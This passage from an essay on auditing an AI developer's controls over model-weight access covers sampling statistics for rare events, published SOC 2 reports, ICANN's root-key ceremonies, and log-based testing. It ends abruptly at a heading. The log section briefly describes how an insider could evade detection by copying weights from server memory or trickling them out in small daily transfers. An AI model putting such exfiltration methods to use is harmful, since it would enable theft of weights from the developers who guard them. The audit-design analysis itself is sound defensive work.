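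Fast testing has its own weaknesses. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier argument and noted that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, but doubt remains about whether the test equipment is trustworthy and correctly recognizes failures. A developer's test copy may also differ from the real export system. Fast testing does not work for the people who approve exports, because they would soon notice 299 strange requests.

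### Evidence that can supplement the tests

Littlewood and Strigini accept that a company may start with some evidence, such as past successes with the same methods, but they show that this evidence is weaker than it looks. If a method has succeeded on all *n* previous projects and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or 83% after four successes. The new project may also differ from the old ones in a way that matters.

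Another reply is that an engineer may be able to show, by inspecting the design or by mathematical proof, that a simple enough control cannot fail in certain ways. This is probably the best argument for trusting a small piece of software that enforces a two-person rule. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of a system, which the real system may not match. A proof about the approval software would not cover an administrator who copies the files from a backup.

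A developer can also avoid depending on a single control. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that don't allow anyone to assume a failure rate below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software, so a plant that needs a lower rate must have separate safety mechanisms. If an approval rule and a limit on outgoing data each failed independently 5% of the time, both would fail together only 0.25% of the time. In experiments, however, separately written programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are difficult for every program. An urgent transfer at night might similarly weaken both of the developer's controls.

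In conservative Bayesian methods, an assessor chooses a prior by stating only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then using the least favorable prior that fits them. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes a simple version that can be applied to exports. Suppose an auditor has inspected the system and is 90% confident that the deviation rate is no more than 1%, but has no other beliefs about it. A customer wants to know whether the rate is below 10%.

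In the worst case, there is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 1% and a 10% chance that it is 10%. After four clean exports, the auditor's confidence that the rate is below 10% is:

(0.9 × 0.99⁴) ÷ (0.9 × 0.99⁴ + 0.1 × 0.9⁴) = 93%

The method gives a defensible answer, but four clean exports add only three percentage points to the confidence gained from inspecting the system. After 25 clean exports, confidence would be 99%.

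Avoiding unsupported beliefs can also make the tests much longer. Salako and Muhammad found that software needing 4,602 clean requests under a uniform prior needed between about 39,000 and 47,000 under worst-case priors. These priors gave a few broad ranges of failure rates the same probabilities as the uniform prior, but spread the probability within each range in the least favorable way.

Industry standards differ on the use of statistics to assess software reliability. The aviation guidance that Littlewood and Strigini criticized relied on good engineering practice and set no numerical targets for software errors, because its drafters did not trust the methods for estimating them. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this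 way. A SOC 2 opinion is closer to the aviation approach, since it offers reasonable assurance without stating a failure rate.

### When deviations come in clusters

Most of these calculations assume that the outcomes of different exports are independent, which is doubtful for rare events. If a developer makes four exports in one month, the same two officers probably approve all of them under the same pressure to open a data center. If they are careless about one, they may well be careless about the others.

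Salako and Zhao use a model that includes the chance that one failure follows another. Suppose half of all exports involve a deviation in the long run, but after one deviation, the next export has a 90% chance of deviating too. The model then gives a 36% chance of four clean exports (0.5 × 0.9³), compared with 6% if the exports were independent. In the extreme case, the officers either follow the procedure for the whole month or ignore it for the whole month. Four clean exports then provide no more evidence than one, and the upper bound goes back up to 95%.

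Salako and Zhao also found that additional clean tests can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence. If the assessor suspects that the results are correlated, a very long clean run may suggest that the tests were too easy or that the checker was missing failures. The exception is a system simple enough that it may have no faults at all. Four exports are too few to produce this effect, but an auditor might have a similar suspicion about an officer who has approved hundreds of access requests and never rejected one.

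### Failures that an attacker chooses

A deviation rate measures how often a control fails across all occasions, but a thief can choose a time when it is likely to fail. Suppose an approval control is weak on one occasion in 20, when a deputy covers for an officer on vacation and approves requests without reading them. A request made at a random time has a 5% chance of going to the deputy, but an employee who knows the vacation schedule can make sure that it does.

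Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* describes a British bank whose cash machines had this kind of weakness. The bank stored each customer's PIN on the card in encrypted form, so that the machines could check it while the central computers were busy. But nothing linked the PIN to the account number. A criminal changed the account number on his own card to someone else's and withdrew money from that account using his own PIN. The bank could not have found the flaw by examining any number of honest withdrawals, because honest customers did not alter their cards.

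Time without a breach is a poor measure of security. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) points out that a system can go without a breach indefinitely if nobody attacks it, and suggests measuring the effort an attacker would need, including money, time and skill. On this view, a year without a theft of weights is good evidence of security only if capable attackers tried to steal them, and the developer may not know whether they did.

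Random selection gives the auditor some protection against a dishonest employee. If the auditor chooses two of four exports after the period ends, the employee cannot know in advance which ones to keep clean. If one export is bad, the auditor has a 50% chance of selecting it. But this works only if the bad export is on the list, and a thief has good reason to keep it off.

The usual tolerable deviation rates of 5% to 10% suit frequent errors that a company can correct. With 10,000 new accounts and a 5% deviation rate, about 500 approvals would be late or missing, but their total cost would be fairly predictable because so many small errors average out.

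Weight exports do not average out in this way. At a 5% deviation rate, a developer with four exports a year has a 19% chance of at least one deviation in a year and a 64% chance over five years. At a 10% rate, the chances are 34% and 88%. The risk of theft is lower, because most deviations would probably be paperwork mistakes, but an attacker would look for occasions when approval is weak.

To keep the five-year chance of any deviation at 5%, the developer would need a deviation rate of about 0.26%. Showing that rate with 95% confidence would take 1,169 clean exports, or about 290 years at four a year.

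## What published Type II reports say when a control was not used

Published Type II reports vary in how clearly they disclose that a company never used a control. A report may mention this in its opening pages or only in the table of test results. Sometimes even the test results don't mention it, because the company described the control as a written policy and the auditor only had to read the policy.

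Few Type II reports are public. Auditors restrict them to customers, business partners, regulators and others who know enough to interpret them, but some companies post theirs online anyway. Three examples are the *SOC 2 Type II Report* from minware, which analyzes how software engineers spend their time; the report from Discourse, which hosts online forums; and *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) from ATPI, a travel booking company. They are a convenience sample, and none comes from a frontier AI developer. All three companies received clean opinions, and a company with a worse result would have less reason to publish it. The reports can show how auditors handle unused controls, but they can't be used to estimate how common such controls are.

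| | minware | Discourse | ATPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 12 months to September 2025 | 12 months to May 2026 | 3 months to February 2025 |
| Auditor | CBIZ CPAs | Schellman | A-LIGN |
| Evidence on incident handling | Response plan and an empty list of incidents | Tickets for a sample of incidents | Tickets for a sample of incidents |
| Evidence of plan testing | Annual tabletop exercise | Latest test of the incident response plan | Disaster recovery test results |
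| Evidence on disposal of equipment or data | Policy, checklist and a log with no disposals | Policies and a list of people with data center access | Policies and a manager's answers; no disposal requests |
| Evidence on emergency changes | A sample of emergency changes | A sample of incidents that required a change | Policy only |
| Sample sizes given | The only new hire | Four quarters | Five new hires |
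| Wording for an unused control | "Control did not operate" | None used | "there were no…" |

CBIZ tested key rotation at minware by inspecting the policy, the settings and one recently completed rotation. The keys were SSH keys, which let staff log in to servers, so replacing them is probably simpler than replacing a root encryption key. The same control also required minware to revoke compromised keys. CBIZ noted no exceptions for the control as a whole, but it did not mention any compromised key, and minware had no recorded security incidents that year, so the revocation part of the control probably never operated. If a developer puts scheduled and emergency rotation into one control, a routine rotation could hide the fact that no emergency rotation took place.

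Discourse lists no control for key rotation. Amazon Web Services (AWS) manages the encryption keys for its cloud servers, and Schellman did not examine AWS.

Neither minware nor Discourse lists a control for break-glass access. The nearest equivalent is minware's rule that emergency software changes must go through the normal approval process afterwards. The company made some emergency changes during the year, and CBIZ checked a sample of them. At ATPI, A-LIGN inspected only the policy for emergency changes, so its result would have been the same whether or not ATPI had made any.

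### A clean opinion on controls that did not operate

In minware's report for October 1, 2024 to September 30, 2025, management asserted that the controls in its description operated effectively throughout the period. In the next item, it stated that the controls for CC6.5 did not operate, because nothing happened that called for them. Under CC6.5, a company should make the data on physical equipment unreadable before it stops protecting the equipment, and minware had disposed of no equipment.

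CBIZ repeated this in an "emphasis of matter" paragraph, which draws readers' attention to something without changing the auditor's opinion. CBIZ stated there that it had not tested the operating effectiveness of the controls under CC6.5. Directly below, it concluded that "the controls stated in the description operated effectively throughout the period", without excluding the CC6.5 controls.

Taken literally, these statements conflict. The rules permit them because a control that did not need to operate has not failed, and the opinion is about whether the company met its security commitments during the period. A company that discarded no equipment cannot have lost data on discarded equipment, so it achieved the control's purpose without using it. But a customer who wants to know whether minware would properly wipe its next old laptop can rely only on a policy and a checklist.

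AWS also hosts the company's production systems and is responsible for disposing of that hardware. CBIZ did not examine AWS. A developer that keeps weights on rented servers could have the same gap in its report, and its customers would need to read the cloud provider's report as well.

The emphasis paragraph is also incomplete. CBIZ's test results cover 79 controls, nine of which have the result "Control did not operate". Only one of the nine is under CC6.5. The other CC6.5 control, which requires disposal policies and procedures, passed its test.

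| Control that did not operate at minware | How CBIZ checked that nothing had called for it |
|---|---|
| Approving changes to internal controls (CC2.2.3) | Inspected the list of control changes |
| Agreeing new confidentiality terms with vendors and partners (CC2.3.1) | Asked the chief executive |
| Telling outside parties about control changes (CC2.3.2) | Inspected the list of control changes |
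| Reporting control failures to management (CC4.2.1) | Inspected tracking records for control changes |
| Removing access for departing staff (CC6.2.2) | Inspected the list of employees |
| Wiping equipment before disposal (CC6.5.2) | Inspected the log of repurposed equipment |
| Handling security incidents (CC7.3.2) | Inspected the list of incidents |
| Following up problems found in vendor reviews (CC9.2.3) | Inspected reviews of a sample of critical vendors |
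| Removing data from former vendors' systems (CC9.2.4) | Inspected the list of vendors |

A customer who stopped reading at CBIZ's signature on page 10 could conclude that disposal was the only untested activity, and would not learn that minware had no security incident to handle and no departing employee whose access it had to remove. A similar omission in a developer's report could hide that the export approval was untested because nobody had exported any weights.

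The evidence that nothing had happened also varied in quality. A list of employees is a good way to find out whether anyone left. But CBIZ relied on the chief executive's answer for confidentiality terms, and checked only a sample for vendor problems. For control failures, it checked whether the company had changed any controls, but a control can fail without anyone changing it.

An empty list of security incidents is the hardest to verify. CBIZ's general procedures for checking a list include inspecting the query that produced it, comparing it with its source and looking for gaps in the sequence. An empty list has no entries to compare or check for gaps, so the auditor depends on the query and the source.

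### Unused controls that are harder to spot

In A-LIGN's report on ATPI, at least four controls had nothing to test during the three-month period. They covered disposing of data and equipment, notifying people about incidents that disrupted the business, requesting permanent fixes after incidents, and responding to failed internal controls. The report has no emphasis paragraph, and management did not mention unused controls in its assertion.

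For each of the four controls, A-LIGN asked a manager about it, inspected the written policy and then looked for a real example. A-LIGN recorded "No exceptions noted" for the first two tests and, for the third, a sentence such as "there were no incidents that required permanent fixes during the review period". A reader who skims the results column will see two passes for every unused control. The disposal result is on page 93 of a report of more than 140 pages.

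One of the four results is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. A-LIGN recorded that no internal controls failed during the period, but it also found that two of the five new employees it sampled had not acknowledged the employee handbook when they joined, although a control required them to. A-LIGN may have been looking only for failures that ATPI had identified itself. If so, the result means only that ATPI had not noticed any. Similarly, a developer's statement that it had no unauthorized exports could mean only that it had not detected any.

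Discourse's test results show no unused controls, partly because of how the company worded its controls. The disposal control at minware requires staff to confirm that data is gone before they dispose of equipment, so it operates only when they dispose of something. Discourse's disposal control requires the company to have documented disposal policies. Schellman inspected the policies, noted no exceptions and did not report whether Discourse had disposed of anything. Discourse's result looks better than minware's but gives the reader less information.

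Policy controls of this kind are common. KPMG's *SOC Reporting Benchmarking* (2024) analyzed more than 400 reports the firm issued in the UK between 2021 and 2023 and found that policies and procedures made up 34% of controls in SOC 2 reports on technology companies.

A developer has the same choice of wording. The control "a documented procedure governs weight exports" can pass every year, whether or not any exports take place. If the control is instead "two officers approve each export before it starts", the auditor has to look for exports and disclose if there were none.

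### What auditors examine when there was no incident

Discourse had enough incidents for Schellman to inspect a sample of tickets and the reviews that staff wrote after high-risk incidents, which are evidence that people responded to real problems. At minware, CBIZ had only the response plan and the annual tabletop exercise, in which staff typically talk through an imaginary incident. CBIZ counted the exercise as a test of the company's commitment to hold one each year, but still marked incident handling as a control that did not operate.

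minware relies on the same three controls for CC7.3, CC7.4 and CC7.5, which cover evaluating, responding to and recovering from incidents. The controls are written procedures, an annual exercise and the handling of actual incidents. The third went unused because there were no incidents, so all the evidence for these criteria came from the documents and the exercise. That evidence shows that the company had decided what to do and had practiced it in some form, but not that staff would notice an intruder or succeed in shutting one out.

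At ATPI, A-LIGN had real incidents to sample, but none had disrupted the business. For recovery, it inspected the results of a disaster recovery test and a test restore from backup. Restoring data tests the equipment as well as the plan, so it is stronger evidence than a discussion. But it only shows that the company can recover lost data, and a developer whose weights have been stolen usually still has its own copy.

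Management's summary statements about incidents can also mislead. Discourse reported no "system incidents" during the year, but the term covered only incidents that resulted from badly designed or ineffective controls, or that led to a significant failure to meet its commitments. Schellman's tests included high-risk security incidents that Discourse had resolved that year.

ATPI stated that no significant incident had affected its services to customers. But A-LIGN described inspecting the ticket for a critical incident that led to an unauthorized disclosure of personal information. The incident may not have affected those services, or it may have happened before the audit period. A-LIGN gave no date, so a customer would have to ask when it happened and what it affected.

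### Three-month and 12-month periods

The three reports do not show the expected rise in unused controls as the audit period gets shorter. minware had nine unused controls in 12 months and Discourse had none, while ATPI had at least four in three months. With only one three-month report, differences between the companies easily outweigh the effect of the period. For example, minware hired one person and lost nobody in 12 months, while ATPI hired at least five people in three.

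CBIZ tested four of minware's controls using only the company's one new hire: acknowledging the handbook, signing a confidentiality agreement, screening before employment and approving access to systems. A three-month audit period would have had only about a one-in-four chance of including that hire. Without it, these four controls would probably have gone untested like the other nine, for a total of 13 out of 79, or about one in six.

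A large AI developer hires often enough that its auditor could test hiring controls in almost any period, but it may export its weights as rarely as minware hires people.

ATPI commits to testing its disaster recovery plan and its backups once a year, so a three-month audit period would usually miss these tests. A-LIGN noted no exceptions for either control. It did not say when the tests took place, so they may have happened before the period began. It also said it inspected minutes of quarterly company meetings for "a sample of quarters", although the period was one quarter long.

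Schellman was clearer about timing, stating that Discourse had tested its incident response plan "during the period". A customer who cares about an annual key rotation should look for those words or a date. Without either, the auditor of a three-month report might have relied on a rotation from the previous year.

### How access controls perform when auditors can test them

KPMG classified 8% of the controls in its reports as system access controls, but these accounted for 17% of the exceptions, or deviations that auditors found and reported. System access controls include access settings and periodic reviews of who has access.

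| Type of control | Share of controls | Share of exceptions | Exceptions relative to share of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| System access | 8% | 17% | 2.1 |
| Authorization | 15% | 15% | 1.0 |
| Management review | 40% | 30% | 0.75 |

KPMG identified lateness and missing evidence as major causes of the system access problems. Both could easily affect a review of break-glass access, which happens after the emergency, when staff have returned to other work. The figures do not measure the chance that a single use of a control will fail, so 17% is not an estimate of a developer's deviation rate. About 60% of the reports also concerned financial services, and many were not SOC 2 reports.

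At Discourse, for example, staff are supposed to review user access every quarter, including the access of privileged users. Schellman tested all four quarters and found that Discourse had missed two of the reviews. Discourse had also missed two of its four reviews of who could enter its data centers.

Schellman explained that it sometimes tests a whole population when the population is small or the event is unique. Testing every quarter mattered here because, if Schellman had tested only two, as firms' frequency tables commonly allow, it would have had a one-in-six chance of picking the two good quarters and finding nothing wrong.

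Schellman still gave Discourse a clean opinion despite the missed reviews. It did not explain why, but other access controls passed, including managers' approval of new access and the removal of former employees' accounts. According to KPMG, an auditor qualifies an opinion when exceptions are material and affect whether the company achieved a criterion or objective. About 20% of KPMG's reports had qualified opinions, often because of problems with access or changes to systems. Discourse responded to the missed reviews by adding automatic reminders, but Schellman gave no opinion on that response.

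KPMG suggests automating access management, partly because people operated 89% of the controls that had exceptions. But manual controls made up 85% to 88% of all controls, depending on the year, so automated controls were only about 10% to 30% less likely than manual ones to have an exception. The argument for having software enforce a two-person rule on exports depends more on how thoroughly an auditor can test the software than on these figures.

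Only 2% of KPMG's Type II reports had no exceptions. CBIZ found no exceptions in the 70 controls it was able to test at minware. The company may be unusually careful, but it had only one new hire and no recorded incidents, so CBIZ had few chances to find a mistake. A developer's export and break-glass controls could likewise go several years without an exception because they are rarely used.

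## Witnessing every event: how the internet's root signing key is audited

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the internet's naming system, uses its most important cryptographic key about four times a year, perhaps as often as an AI developer exports model weights. ICANN uses the key only at scripted, filmed ceremonies attended by its auditor and other observers. Every audit since 2010 has ended without an exception.

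A developer could handle planned exports of model weights similarly. The method works poorly for emergency access, and it protects weights less well than keys because ICANN can replace a stolen key, while a developer can't make stolen weights useless by replacing them.

### What the root key does

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Programs called resolvers look up these addresses for users. A system of digital signatures, DNSSEC, lets resolvers detect forged answers.

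The signatures form a chain that starts with the root key signing key (KSK). *Root KSK Rollover 2026* (Arends, 2026) calls it the single trust anchor for DNSSEC. ICANN keeps the private half of the key and signs with it, and resolvers around the world use the public half to check the signatures. The KSK signs the zone signing key, which Verisign uses to sign the root zone. The root zone lists the servers responsible for .com, .nl and every other top-level domain.

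Someone who copied the private half of the KSK could sign a false version of the root zone, and resolvers would accept it as genuine. If the thief could also deliver the false answers, for example by controlling the victims' network, they could send people to the wrong servers.

Being unable to use the key would also be serious. In ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020), the board warned that if nobody could hold the next ceremony, name lookups would fail worldwide from July of that year.

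### What happens at a ceremony

The KSK is stored in hardware security modules, devices that hold a key and sign with it internally. ICANN keeps them switched off in safes at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia, and normally alternates between the two. The main steps below come from ICANN's SOC 3 report for the year to November 2023. SOC 3 reports are public and use the same criteria as SOC 2. The description of Verisign's request comes from CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023).

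1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends ICANN a file of the public keys that need signatures for the next calendar quarter.
2. The participants enter the secure facility. Staff open the safes, and volunteers from outside ICANN, called crypto officers, supply the physical keys to the deposit boxes inside.
3. Staff assemble the equipment, none of which connects to a network. They check that the computer has no hard drive or battery, and that its operating system is the correct version. Anyone can check a published copy of that system.
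4. The crypto officers' smartcards activate the hardware module. There are seven cards for each site, and at least three must be present.
5. Staff load Verisign's file from removable media, and the module signs the keys.
6. Staff switch off the equipment, seal it in tamper-evident bags and return it to the safes. An internal witness attests that the ceremony followed the script.

The script for each key ceremony lists every step. *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) explains that ICANN streams the ceremony and that observers can interrupt if something concerns them. Davies runs the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), the ICANN function that manages the key. IANA posts the videos, scripts and software online after each ceremony. It held its 60th ceremony on February 11, 2026, and *Root DNSSEC KSK Ceremony 60 Materials* (Foley, 2026) announced the publication of that ceremony's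 materials eight days later.

### What the auditor examines

ICANN's SOC 3 report lists a third-party auditor among the ceremony roles. The auditor comes from the firm performing the SOC 3 examination, watches the ceremony and attests that it followed the script. ICANN does not state that an auditor has attended every ceremony, but the firm can use the recordings to examine any it missed.

An auditor who watches every ceremony in a year doesn't need to sample them or worry about backdated approvals. Staff know they are being watched, but this is true at every ceremony, whether or not the auditor attends.

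The public report describes the auditor's procedures only in general terms and doesn't list tests or results, so readers can't tell how the auditor tested a particular control over the root key. According to IANA's *Audit Programs*, there is also a confidential SOC 2 report, but it covers other IANA systems. Readers can still watch the ceremony and compare it with the script, which almost no customer of an ordinary company can do.

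The audit also has a narrow scope. ICANN defines the system as beginning when a ceremony starts and ending when it closes. The auditor did not examine Equinix, which runs the data centers and controls the outer two layers of physical security. ICANN mentions badge readers, cameras and motion alarms that guard the key between ceremonies, but it leaves each site's physical access control systems out of its description of the system.

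The evidence is therefore strongest for the ceremonies, when many people are watching the key, but a thief would probably act in the months between them. The tamper-evident bags should reveal a break-in at the site's next ceremony, but each site normally hosts one only about every six months.

### Sixteen clean audits

IANA (2026) announced the sixteenth consecutive exception-free audit of the root key, for the period ending November 30, 2025. The audit periods run without a gap from June 15, 2010, so every ceremony between those dates falls within an audit period.

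IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists 59 ceremonies by November 2025, fewer than the 64 expected from four a year for 16 years, partly because there were only two each in 2020 and 2021. If all 59 were clean and independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 5.0%, so even this unusually long record cannot show by itself that fewer than one ceremony in 20 goes wrong. IANA scheduled four more for 2026, and if they were all clean, the bound would fall only to about 4.6%.

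If a customer counts only the 16 ceremonies from 2022 to 2025, after normal attendance resumed following the pandemic, the bound rises to 17%.

Sixteen clean audits in a row is still remarkable, given that only 2% of KPMG's Type II reports had no exceptions. The ceremonies probably help, since a script and several witnesses make mistakes easy to catch and correct immediately. The narrow scope may also help.

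An auditor can report no exceptions even if staff had to fix a fault in front of witnesses during a ceremony. Davies explains that participants may depart from the script if witnesses see the departure and staff account for it. Confusingly, IANA calls these departures "exceptions" too. Counting such a ceremony as clean is reasonable, but it means the 5.0% bound applies only to failures serious enough for the auditor to report.

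### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On February 11, 2020, the day before the 40th ceremony, staff tried to upgrade the lock on a safe in El Segundo. The lock accepted the combination, but the safe would not open. A locksmith spent about 20 hours over two days drilling into it. Davies said that in ten years of ceremonies, IANA had always fixed problems on the day.

The ceremony took place four days late, which did no harm because it was to sign keys for April to June. IANA said in *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) that the fault did not threaten the contents of the safe. Maintenance of this kind has its own "administrative ceremonies", which auditors examine to the same standard. IANA later revised these ceremonies to make them more transparent.

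The pandemic forced a bigger change at the next ceremony, in April. Crypto officers could not travel, so ICANN prepared four options, from holding a normal ceremony to suspending DNSSEC signing. It consulted its auditor and others, revised its written rules on April 6, and got the board's approval on April 16. A week later, it held the ceremony in El Segundo with only its own staff in the room.

According to Kühne's *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*, four crypto officers sent their credentials to staff members who acted for them. Three smartcards are enough to activate the hardware module, so ICANN's staff briefly had physical control of everything they needed to use the key. The crypto officers watched by video and could interrupt. Staff also signed nine months of keys instead of three so the next ceremony could wait until February 2021.

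When ICANN was still considering using the credentials without the volunteers present, Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that doing so would "shatter confidence" in the model. But ICANN's *SOC Audits Confirm Proper Controls in Place for IANA Functions* (2021) reported that the accounting firm RSM found no exceptions for the year to November 2020, which included the jammed safe and the April ceremony. RSM's auditors had taken part in that ceremony remotely.

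The following year had only two ceremonies, and ICANN's SOC 3 report for the year to November 2021 disclosed that one of them used the modified procedure. The auditor again gave a clean opinion.

ICANN followed its rules as revised, so the auditor had no deviation to report. Myasoedov was judging the revised rules themselves, which gave less protection against staff colluding. ICANN made the change openly and had a good reason for it. A less careful developer could amend its export policy the day before an export to require one officer's approval instead of two, and the export would comply. An auditor who attends an export should therefore also check when the developer last changed the rules and whether the new rules still meet the criteria.

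### Replacing the key

ICANN has replaced the root key only twice. Resolvers need the new public key before ICANN starts signing with the new private key, or they will reject genuine answers. Most get it automatically. A resolver can add a new key to its list of trusted keys after observing it in the root zone for 30 days (Wessels and Arends, 2026).

ICANN planned the first replacement of the root signing key for October 11, 2017. In the months before, resolvers sent confusing signals about which keys they held, and some appeared not to have the new one. ICANN postponed the change by a year and used the time to contact software developers and resolver operators who had not updated their systems. *The Recent KSK Rollover* (ICANN, 2018) reports that the change took place on October 11, 2018, and that operators were well prepared.

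The pandemic disrupted the original plan to replace the key every three years. IANA generated a new key in April 2023 but retired it unused because the manufacturer was ending support for the hardware modules. That year's audit was clean. An observer at the ceremony could confirm that staff generated the key correctly, but not that ICANN would be able to use it.

IANA generated another key in April 2024, and it replaced the old one on October 11, 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relayed ICANN's statement that the change went as planned and that ICANN was assessing reports of affected systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* described two isolated cases, one in which some older mail servers could no longer look up signed domains and another in which a user's router recognized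 only the old key. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on January 11, 2027.

Problems like these occur outside the system that ICANN's auditor examines, so the auditor can check how ICANN handled the new key but not whether every resolver was ready for it.

The long record of ceremonies also includes much rarer operations, for which the evidence is weaker:

| Event | Times it has happened | 95% upper bound on the failure rate, if all were clean |
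|---|---|---|
| Ceremony | 59 by November 2025 | 5% |
| Generating a new root key | 4 | 53% |
| Planned replacement of the key in use | 2 | 78% |
| Emergency replacement | 0 | 100% |

The SOC 3 report for the year to November 2023 lists ICANN's commitment to replace the key "within a reasonable time" if ICANN loses it or suspects that someone has compromised it. The report does not mention that ICANN has never had to do this.

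The planned replacements provide little evidence about how an emergency replacement would go. The latest took almost two and a half years from generating the key to using it. The automatic method would also be less trustworthy after a theft, because resolvers accept a new key if the current key has signed it, and the thief could sign one too. Davies has raised the possibility of preparing a standby key, which ICANN would need to store separately so that one disaster could not destroy both.

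### Verisign's half of the system

Verisign has its own auditor for the zone signing key, the accounting firm Grant Thornton. Grant Thornton gave a clean opinion for calendar year 2025 in Verisign's *System and Organization Controls (SOC) for Service Organizations*. Verisign protects its key quite differently from the company that manages the root key signing key.

| | ICANN's key signing key | Verisign's zone signing key |
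|---|---|---|
| Storage | Switched off in safes between ceremonies | Some hardware modules online, others in safes |
| Replacement | Twice since 2010 | Every quarter, by an automated process |
| Ceremonies | Use the key and occasionally generate a new one | Generate new keys |
| Participants | Staff, outside volunteers, witnesses and an auditor | Several vetted people; no outside witness role described |
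| Ceremony records | Videos, scripts and software, all public | Records that every participant signs |

Verisign has to sign the root zone whenever its contents change, which is too often for witnesses to attend every signing. Its auditor has to rely more on the software and on the controls over the people who run it.

A developer could similarly have witnesses attend when it creates a root encryption key or sends weights to a new site, and use software to control the routine loading of weights onto servers. The auditor would then need different evidence for the witnessed events and the automated loading.

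### How well the method suits model weights

A planned export is the weight-access event most like a root key ceremony. A developer that is opening a data center knows well in advance that it will export weights there, and an auditor could easily attend four exports a year. Scheduled rotation of a root encryption key would also be a good event to witness. The developer would probably not want to stream either event, but it could invite outside witnesses who sign confidentiality agreements.

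An auditor who witnesses an engineer typing commands into a terminal would learn very little without a script written in advance, a way to check that the software is the approved version, and proof that the files are going to the approved destination. ICANN provides the first two by publishing its scripts and software.

Emergency access is much harder to witness. ICANN could tolerate a four-day delay because it signs keys well before it needs them, but an engineer who needs break-glass access during an outage can't wait for an auditor to arrive. Davies said spreading roles around the world to prevent collusion is "basically your worst enemy" when recovering from a crisis like the pandemic. Witnessing every use of research access would also be impractical if researchers made 200 unscheduled requests a year, and an auditor who attended only a few would be sampling again.

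Theft also has different consequences for a signing key than for model weights. Davies explains that ICANN designed its system mainly to prevent undetected access, because it can replace the key if it discovers an intrusion. A tamper-evident bag helps because it shows whether someone has opened it, even though it doesn't stop them. Stolen weights stay usable, so a developer needs stronger barriers against theft and gains less from discovering it afterwards.

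The root key exists in only a few devices, and using one of them secretly would require access to a safe and at least three smartcards. This gives the auditor some reason to believe the list of ceremonies is complete. Model weights, however, are usually stored on many servers and in backups, so an auditor could watch all four official exports and still miss a fifth copy. The auditor therefore also needs records from the systems that store the weights.

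## What system records can show that samples cannot

An auditor who starts from a developer's approved requests can check whether the approvals were in order, but will never find access that nobody requested. To find such access, the auditor has to start from the records of the systems that store, decrypt and transmit the weights, and look for a matching approval for each access. System records can also show whether a safeguard stayed on all year, even if nobody exported any weights. This evidence is only as reliable as the records' protection against tampering by the people whose actions they document.

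### Starting from the access instead of the approval

Auditors call this choice the direction of testing. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a standard for financial audits that does not bind a SOC 2 auditor, the relevance of evidence depends partly on whether the test looks for overstatement or understatement. An auditor looking for invented sales starts from the sales in the books and checks for matching deliveries, while one looking for unrecorded sales starts from the deliveries and checks the books. Unapproved access to weights is like an unrecorded sale because it has no approval record, so an auditor looking for it has to start from the system's access records.

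Suppose a developer's approval system lists ten weight-access events in a year. The auditor inspects all ten and finds two valid approvals for each. But the storage system's log contains 40,012 large reads of weight files. Serving systems made 40,000 of them under fixed permissions, and the auditor sets these aside after confirming that the accounts belong to serving software. People, or processes that people started, made the other 12. The auditor compares the account, files and time of each of these 12 reads with the approvals.

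| Accesses by people | Matching record | Auditor's next step |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | An approval for the same account, files and time | Inspect the approval |
| 1 | An approval that expired two days before the access | Record a deviation and find out why the access still worked |
| 1 | No approval, but a break-glass alarm | Look for the review that should have followed |
| 1 | None | Treat it as a possible theft |

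The auditor had inspected all ten approvals and still missed everything in the last three rows.

Auditors can also match in the other direction, from approved exports to the storage log. If staff confirm that an approved export took place but the log has no record of it, the log is incomplete.

Storage logs can also miss some ways of stealing weights. If an engineer took encrypted weight files from an old backup and decrypted them later, the key service's log should contain a request for the key. Someone who controls a serving computer could copy the weights from its memory without touching the main storage or requesting a key, and perhaps only the network log would show the transfer. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up two terabytes, so a single transfer of that size should stand out, but a thief could instead send 10 gigabytes a day for 200 days, which might look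 like ordinary traffic.

Software can do most of the matching, so the auditor can test all 40,012 reads instead of a sample of 25. The PCAOB gives effective automation as one reason to test a whole population.

### Checking that the list is complete

The developer's own staff usually extract the logs, so the auditor has to test what they provide. The PCAOB requires financial auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of information from the company, or to test the controls over it. They must also judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough. A log that attributes an access to "admin" is not precise enough if six engineers share that account.

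Radical Compliance's *PCAOB Alert on Company-Produced Evidence* explains that auditors who understand where data came from can better decide how to test it. For weight access, the auditor would watch someone run the query and read its filters. A query that covers one storage location will miss a copy in another, and a search for "export" may miss an operation the system records as "copy".

The auditor also needs to know which models exist. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) advises auditors to obtain a complete inventory of the models a company developed or modified during the period, then compare it with training job logs, code repositories and deployment pipelines. If a team retrained a model and never registered the result, nobody would think to search the logs for access to its weights.

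The auditor can also check the developer's records against outside ones. A cloud provider's bill shows how much data left the developer's account, and a partner's storage log shows what arrived. The PCAOB considers evidence from a knowledgeable independent source more reliable than evidence only from inside the company, and prefers evidence the auditor obtains directly. When two sources disagree, the auditor has to do enough further work to resolve the difference.

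According to the contents list at World of Books, AICPA's SOC 2 guide covers how auditors should describe their tests of whether company-produced information is reliable, so customers may be able to see how thorough those tests were.

### When administrators can edit the logs

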